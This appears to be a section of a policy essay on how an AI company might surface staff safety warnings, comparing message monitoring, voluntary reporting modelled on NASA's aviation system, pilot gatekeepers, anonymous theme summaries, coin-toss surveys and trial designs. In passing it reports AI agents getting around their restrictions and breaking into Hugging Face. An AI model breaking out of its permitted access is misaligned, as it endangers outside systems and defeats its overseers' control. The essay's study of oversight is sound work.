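A monitor that reads every message gives engineers the most reason to keep quiet, and managers who control a monitor can easily switch it off before a launch. A company can instead limit what the software reads, let authors decide whether a concern goes further, hide their names, or search only after something has gone wrong. Each option misses some warnings that reading every message would find, but could still work better overall if staff keep writing frankly.

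### Tickets and logs instead of conversations

Reading every message is the only design that could pick up a doubt in a nine-person channel and connect it with a stray remark in another. But it searches the material in which warnings are rarest, so it produces the most false alarms for each real warning.

The company could instead limit the monitor to incident tickets, test results, launch documents and technical channels. People mostly expect strangers to read these, so the monitor would take away little privacy. A monitor limited to incident records could probably have linked OpenAI's June and July alerts. It could also have found the dropped transcripts without the engineer's message, by comparing the number of runs entering the scoring script with the number coming out. But it would have missed Forkner's chat about MCAS.

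A narrow monitor also tends to miss dangers that nobody has defined. In 1986 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using software that detects when aircraft fly too close together. Tamuz notes that the software produces more reliable counts than voluntary reporting, but that its precise definitions mostly identify conditions people already know about. Controllers once left a near miss over LaGuardia Airport unreported because it did not fit the formal definition of an operational error. An AI company that monitored only logs and tickets would probably count known problems reliably but discover few new ones.

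### Asking the author first

An assistant could read each message and respond only to its author. When the engineer posted about the dropped transcripts, it might reply, "This could affect Monday's launch. Do you want to send it to the safety team, with or without your name?" Nobody else would see anything unless the engineer agreed.

False alarms would be much less of a burden because the whole staff would share them. Suppose the assistant flags 155 messages a day at the company of 3,000, as the looser monitor did, and 4.5 of them are real warnings. Each employee would see a prompt about once every 19 working days. If authors forwarded half of the real warnings and 5% of the false alarms, the safety team would receive about ten messages a day, and nearly a quarter would be real, compared with 3% without the authors' help. Those forwarding rates are guesses, but authors know what they meant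 better than any reviewer.

This design works best for warnings that people would otherwise not pass on. An engineer who would never fill in a form might press a button. It is poor at connecting a warning split between two people, since both would have to agree to send their part. People with serious concerns may also be the most likely to decline.

The company should not record who declined the assistant's prompts to report a concern. After an accident, that list would name everyone who had one and chose not to report it. Daily totals of prompts shown and accepted would be enough to tell whether people use the assistant.

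### Two million voluntary reports

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 had the same misunderstanding and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. According to NASA (2021), the United pilots had told their company, but it had no way to share the warning with other airlines. The pilots' organisation AOPA says instead that United did report the incident, but the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information.

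The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, and NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System the next year, to keep the people who report lapses separate from the people who punish them. By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports, including 106,087 that year, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It handles them as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends in a report, with a name and address on a strip at the top.
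2. Two analysts screen it within five working days and decide how much further work it needs. Staff combine reports about the same event into one record.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something.
4. Staff return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, remove anything else that identifies the person, and destroy the original.
5. If the report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert without names to an organisation that can fix it.

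The proof of filing is valuable because the FAA will not fine people, or suspend their licences, for an accidental violation that they reported within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. A regulation quoted in NASA (2016) also bars the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. Some pilots send only a terse note, apparently to protect themselves, but Tamuz found that others describe dangers even when they have no violation to excuse.

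NASA had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, or about one for every 280 reports. After one of them, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might not see in bad weather. But NASA can only recommend such repairs, as with the Boeing 757.

The system has also had too few analysts. According to an older InvestigateWest article, about ten part-time experts read every report but fully processed only 20%. In *Stuck on a Plateau* (2004), Hart, writing from the FAA's safety office, called for tools to "separate sparse quantities of gold from large quantities of gravel". Language models can now do some of this. They could rank reports by severity, as Chen and colleagues' model did for hospitals, and link reports that describe the same event in different words.

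An AI company that used software only to sort and link voluntary reports would lose very little candour, because every author chose to report. It would also have fewer false alarms, because somebody had already judged each problem worth reporting. But it would miss everything that staff never thought to report, including the dropped transcripts. The private assistant would help by turning a passing remark into a report.

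### Only the gatekeeper knows the crew

Airlines also run a programme that is much closer to surveillance. Recorders on the aircraft measure how it is flying, and software searches the data for anything outside set limits, such as a bank of more than 45 degrees, whether or not the pilot reports it.

The software hides the crew's identity early in the process. A gatekeeper is a trusted person who can see identities and passes on only what safety requires. In the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), the gatekeeper is typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' union, who can look up the crew only for a limited time. If analysts want to know why an aircraft banked at 60 degrees, the gatekeeper has to agree before anyone contacts the pilots, and is normally the one who calls them.

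IFALPA's *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023), a model contract from the international federation of pilots' associations, is stricter. The gatekeeper may identify a crew to the monitoring group only if the group agrees unanimously. Pilots may decline an interview without punishment, and nothing goes on their personal files. Either side can revoke the agreement over proven misuse of the data. The group must also track how many calls the gatekeeper makes, because too many could make each one less valuable.

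In 2026, 57 operators had such flight-data monitoring programmes, according to the FAA's *Supporting Statement A*. The largest pilots' union, ALPA (2026), wrote to the FAA in support. This is good evidence that skilled professionals will accept close monitoring if someone they trust controls who can see their names. It is weaker evidence about monitoring messages, because the recorders measure the aircraft and not what pilots say about their employer. Engineers who dislike being monitored can also stop writing messages, while pilots can't fly without producing flight data.

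At an AI company, staff could elect a gatekeeper who would receive each alert, speak to the author and report the hazard without naming them. The author would often be easy to guess, though. The engineer's channel has nine members, and perhaps only one of them works on the scoring script.

Hiding the author also makes an alert less persuasive, because the recipient gets a paraphrase instead of the engineer's own words. The gatekeeper could make up for this by checking the facts, since a count of the missing transcripts is convincing no matter who noticed them. But checking a tester's feeling that a model seems slightly off requires talking to the tester, so a gatekeeper would help less with warnings like the one about GPT-4o.

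### What aviation has and AI companies lack

NASA neither employs nor licenses pilots, so they have little reason to fear reporting to it. An AI company that collected its own staff's warnings would hold the reports and also employ the people who made them. It could pay an outside body to keep their names, under a contract that barred the company from asking for them, though a court might still order the body to hand them over.

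The FAA could promise pilots immunity because it was the one they feared. Engineers mostly fear their employer, so the employer would have to make the promise. At OpenAI, the dismissal of three safety staff in October has probably made such a promise harder to believe, regardless of whose account of the reasons is right.

Airlines also negotiated with unions. The FAA's 2004 guidance on flight data followed about ten years of discussion and rule-making with airlines and unions, according to Flight Safety Foundation. No leading AI company appears to have an agreement like the pilots', under which a staff representative can withhold a name or end the programme. Without such an agreement, management can change the rules at any time.

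The FAA pools safety data from operators that account for 99% of operations in US airspace. Because many of these companies do nearly the same thing, pooling reveals patterns and helps hide where a report came from. It would hide less in AI, where only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems. A report about agents breaking into Hugging Face, for example, would immediately identify OpenAI. Still, Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own models' break-ins only after OpenAI's became public, and all three companies might have learned something by sharing information earlier.

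Finally, American law limits the disclosure of airlines' voluntary safety reports and flight data. Hart named punishment, publicity, criminal prosecution and civil lawsuits as deterrents to reporting, and thought lawsuits were perhaps the biggest in the United States. AI companies have no comparable protection for their staff's warnings, and a company that expects a lawsuit cannot destroy the originals as NASA does.

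An AI company could adopt some of this on its own, such as an elected gatekeeper and a written promise not to discipline anyone over what an alert contains. Doing so might also save money. Hart reports that the first airlines with such programmes quickly cut their operating and maintenance costs, and an AI company that found its broken tests sooner would waste less computing power.

### Themes without names

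A company could also find out what worries its staff without finding out who is worried. The best technical model is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how customers use its chatbot, Claude, and renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. A small language model summarises each conversation in a sentence or two, leaving out names and other identifying details.
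2. Software converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then sorts them into groups.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Anthropic has not published the minimums.
4. A larger model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
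5. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still reveals something private.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

The protection is good but incomplete. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that outside researchers spent two weeks trying to identify users from published results and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used a local copy of the system and synthetic medical chats to show that layered protections like these can still leak one person's information.

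If applied to staff messages, the third step would discard the engineer's warning, because a group of one is always too small. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot find a single rare case, however serious.

A summary of themes across messages could be much better at revealing the normalization of deviance. One message about an agent getting around its restrictions looks routine, but a report that 60 people in ten teams had mentioned such incidents that month would be hard to dismiss. If OpenAI's staff were writing about such incidents before the Hugging Face attack, a summary might have shown the board how common they had become.

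These summaries can also exaggerate. Anthropic warns that they sometimes "assume the worst", and that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question requires one, so a company would have to let the model answer "nothing notable". Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) points out that errors are hard to catch because researchers cannot read the underlying conversations. A manager who doubted a theme would have the same difficulty.

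Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check when it uses Clio to look for misuse, and a few authorised staff can trace those results to individual accounts. That is reasonable for catching abusers, but it shows that the operator of such a system can turn off anonymity. Employees would want somebody outside management to control that setting.

### Searching only after an incident

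The company could search messages only after something goes wrong. An incident ticket, a failed safeguard or a near miss would allow a search of, say, the previous 60 days, using terms from the ticket. The head of incident response and the staff's gatekeeper would both have to approve it. Similarly, after an aircraft accident, NASA's analysts routinely search their database for near accidents in similar conditions.

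Searching messages after an incident takes the fewest resources of any way to find unconnected warnings, and it produces few false alarms, but it depends on small incidents coming before large ones. Smaller incidents preceded both the Hugging Face attack and the Challenger accident, but some disasters happen without any. The company should therefore allow a search after quite minor incidents.

In ordinary weeks, staff would have little reason to write less. After a serious incident, they would reasonably suspect that the company was looking for someone to blame, so the company would have to rule out using the results to discipline anyone. It would also have to keep messages long enough to search them.

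### A survey and a coin

All these designs depend on somebody writing something down or reporting it. An anonymous survey can reach people who have done neither. Every three months, the company could ask staff whether they know of a safeguard that colleagues trust too much, and whether they have kept a safety concern to themselves.

Because people may doubt that the survey is anonymous, it can use a method from survey research in which each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals little about any individual. Suppose all 3,000 staff reply and 55% say yes. About 50% would have said yes because of the coin, and the other five points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 10% of staff have kept a concern to themselves. With 3,000 replies, the margin of error is nearly four percentage points, which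 is acceptable, but for a team of nine it would be too large for the result to be useful.

The answer shows how many people are holding back, but not what they know. Free-text questions can add some detail, but nobody can ask an anonymous author what they meant. A quarterly survey would also probably come too late for Monday's launch.

### A trial on old messages

A company could test several of these designs on its own archive before it monitors anyone's new messages. For example, it could choose ten past incidents and have an outside team copy the messages from the 30 days before each one, leaving out anything added later, including edits to old tickets. The team would add 40 months from similar projects when nothing went wrong, and shuffle all 50. Reviewers would receive the resulting alerts at a realistic pace and decide which to escalate, without knowing which months had ended in an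 incident.

The outcome must not influence the software's results either. A model trained on news stories about the Hugging Face attack might flag the run-up to it because of those stories, so the testers would need to use an older model or disguise the details. OpenAI's staff would also recognise the incident, so the reviewers should come from outside the company.

The testers should first measure lead time, counting back from the last moment when somebody could have prevented the harm, not from the harm itself. At NASA, Rocha's email came eleven days before Columbia broke up but only a day before the last date when a rescue seemed conceivable.

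The trial's precision has to be adjusted for how often incidents occur in ordinary use. Suppose reviewers escalate a relevant alert in six of the ten incident months, and escalate something in eight of the 40 quiet ones. In the trial, 43% of the months with an escalation ended in an incident (6 of 14). If only one month in 50 ends in an incident in ordinary use, that figure would fall to about 6%. With only ten incidents, finding six is also consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, so companies would learn much more by running the same trial and pooling their results.

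The testers could check whether alerts change decisions by giving 80 managers the original papers from a past launch decision and including the alert for a random half. Suppose 22 of the 40 managers with the alert delayed the launch, compared with 10 of the other 40. If the alert had no effect, a gap that large would occur in only about one in a hundred trials. Managers would probably delay real launches less often, because a real delay has consequences for them.

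The trial itself intrudes on privacy, since staff wrote those messages without expecting anyone to study them. The company should begin with tickets and technical channels, and add private conversations only from people who volunteer them.

### A trial on working teams

If the results were good, the company could turn the monitor on for a few randomly chosen teams and add the others over the following year. It would compare monitored teams with teams still waiting, using the coin survey, the number of voluntary reports, and the share of newly discovered flaws that somebody had already written about. The number of reports is not enough by itself, because reports can increase without a change in accident rates. Reports to NASA's system rose tenfold between 1983 and 1991 while accident rates stayed roughly constant, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

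Teams still waiting for the monitor will know it is coming and may become guarded too, which would make the monitor look less harmful than it is. The company should therefore start measuring several months before it announces anything.

Planted warnings can test the whole process from warning to response. Testers could break a dummy safety test, have a cooperating engineer mention it in passing, and measure how long someone with authority takes to respond. Staff should know beforehand that such exercises happen, or they will feel tricked when they discover one.

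Success with invented messages may not carry over to real ones. When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on invented conversations, it correctly categorized 94% of ordinary ones but only 84% of those about harmful subjects. They attribute part of the drop to poorer test data, because the model used to write the conversations produced evasive text on such subjects.

The company should also decide in advance what result would make it turn the monitor off. One sensible limit is the break-even fall in written concerns.

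### The designs against the six premises

The table compares the designs on the six premises of the argument for monitoring. A gatekeeper could make people more candid in any design that handles names, but would add some delay.

| Design | 1. Someone wrote it down | 2. Those in charge lacked it | 3. Software can find it | 4. Recipients act | 5. Staff stay candid | 6. Nobody defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
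| Reading all messages | Any message will do | Often true of stray remarks | Hardest, with the most false alarms | Original words help, but volume tires reviewers | Least likely | Staff can phone or use Signal |
| Tickets, logs and technical channels | Needs a formal record or data | Less often, except across teams | Easier, but misses undefined dangers | Data make alerts harder to dismiss | Fairly likely | Bland tickets; raw logs are harder to fake |
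| Private assistant | Needs a message and a willing author | Often | Authors remove most false alarms | Author can answer questions | Likely, if nobody records refusals | Managers can discourage its use |
| Sorting voluntary reports | Reporting creates the record | Often | Easier, since people chose to report | Reporter can add detail | Most likely, with protection from discipline | Defensive reports can swamp it |
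| Themes without names | Needs many people to write | Often true of gradual change | Misses lone warnings | Vague, and hard to check | Likely, if the minimums stay on | Managers can change the settings |
| Search after an incident | Needs messages that still exist | Often true of scattered facts | Easiest, but needs an incident first | The incident already has attention | Likely, if nobody uses it for blame | Deleting chats defeats it |
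| Anonymous survey | Not needed | Often true of unspoken worries | No search, but little detail | Slow and vague | Most likely, and it measures candour | Managers can press staff to answer well |
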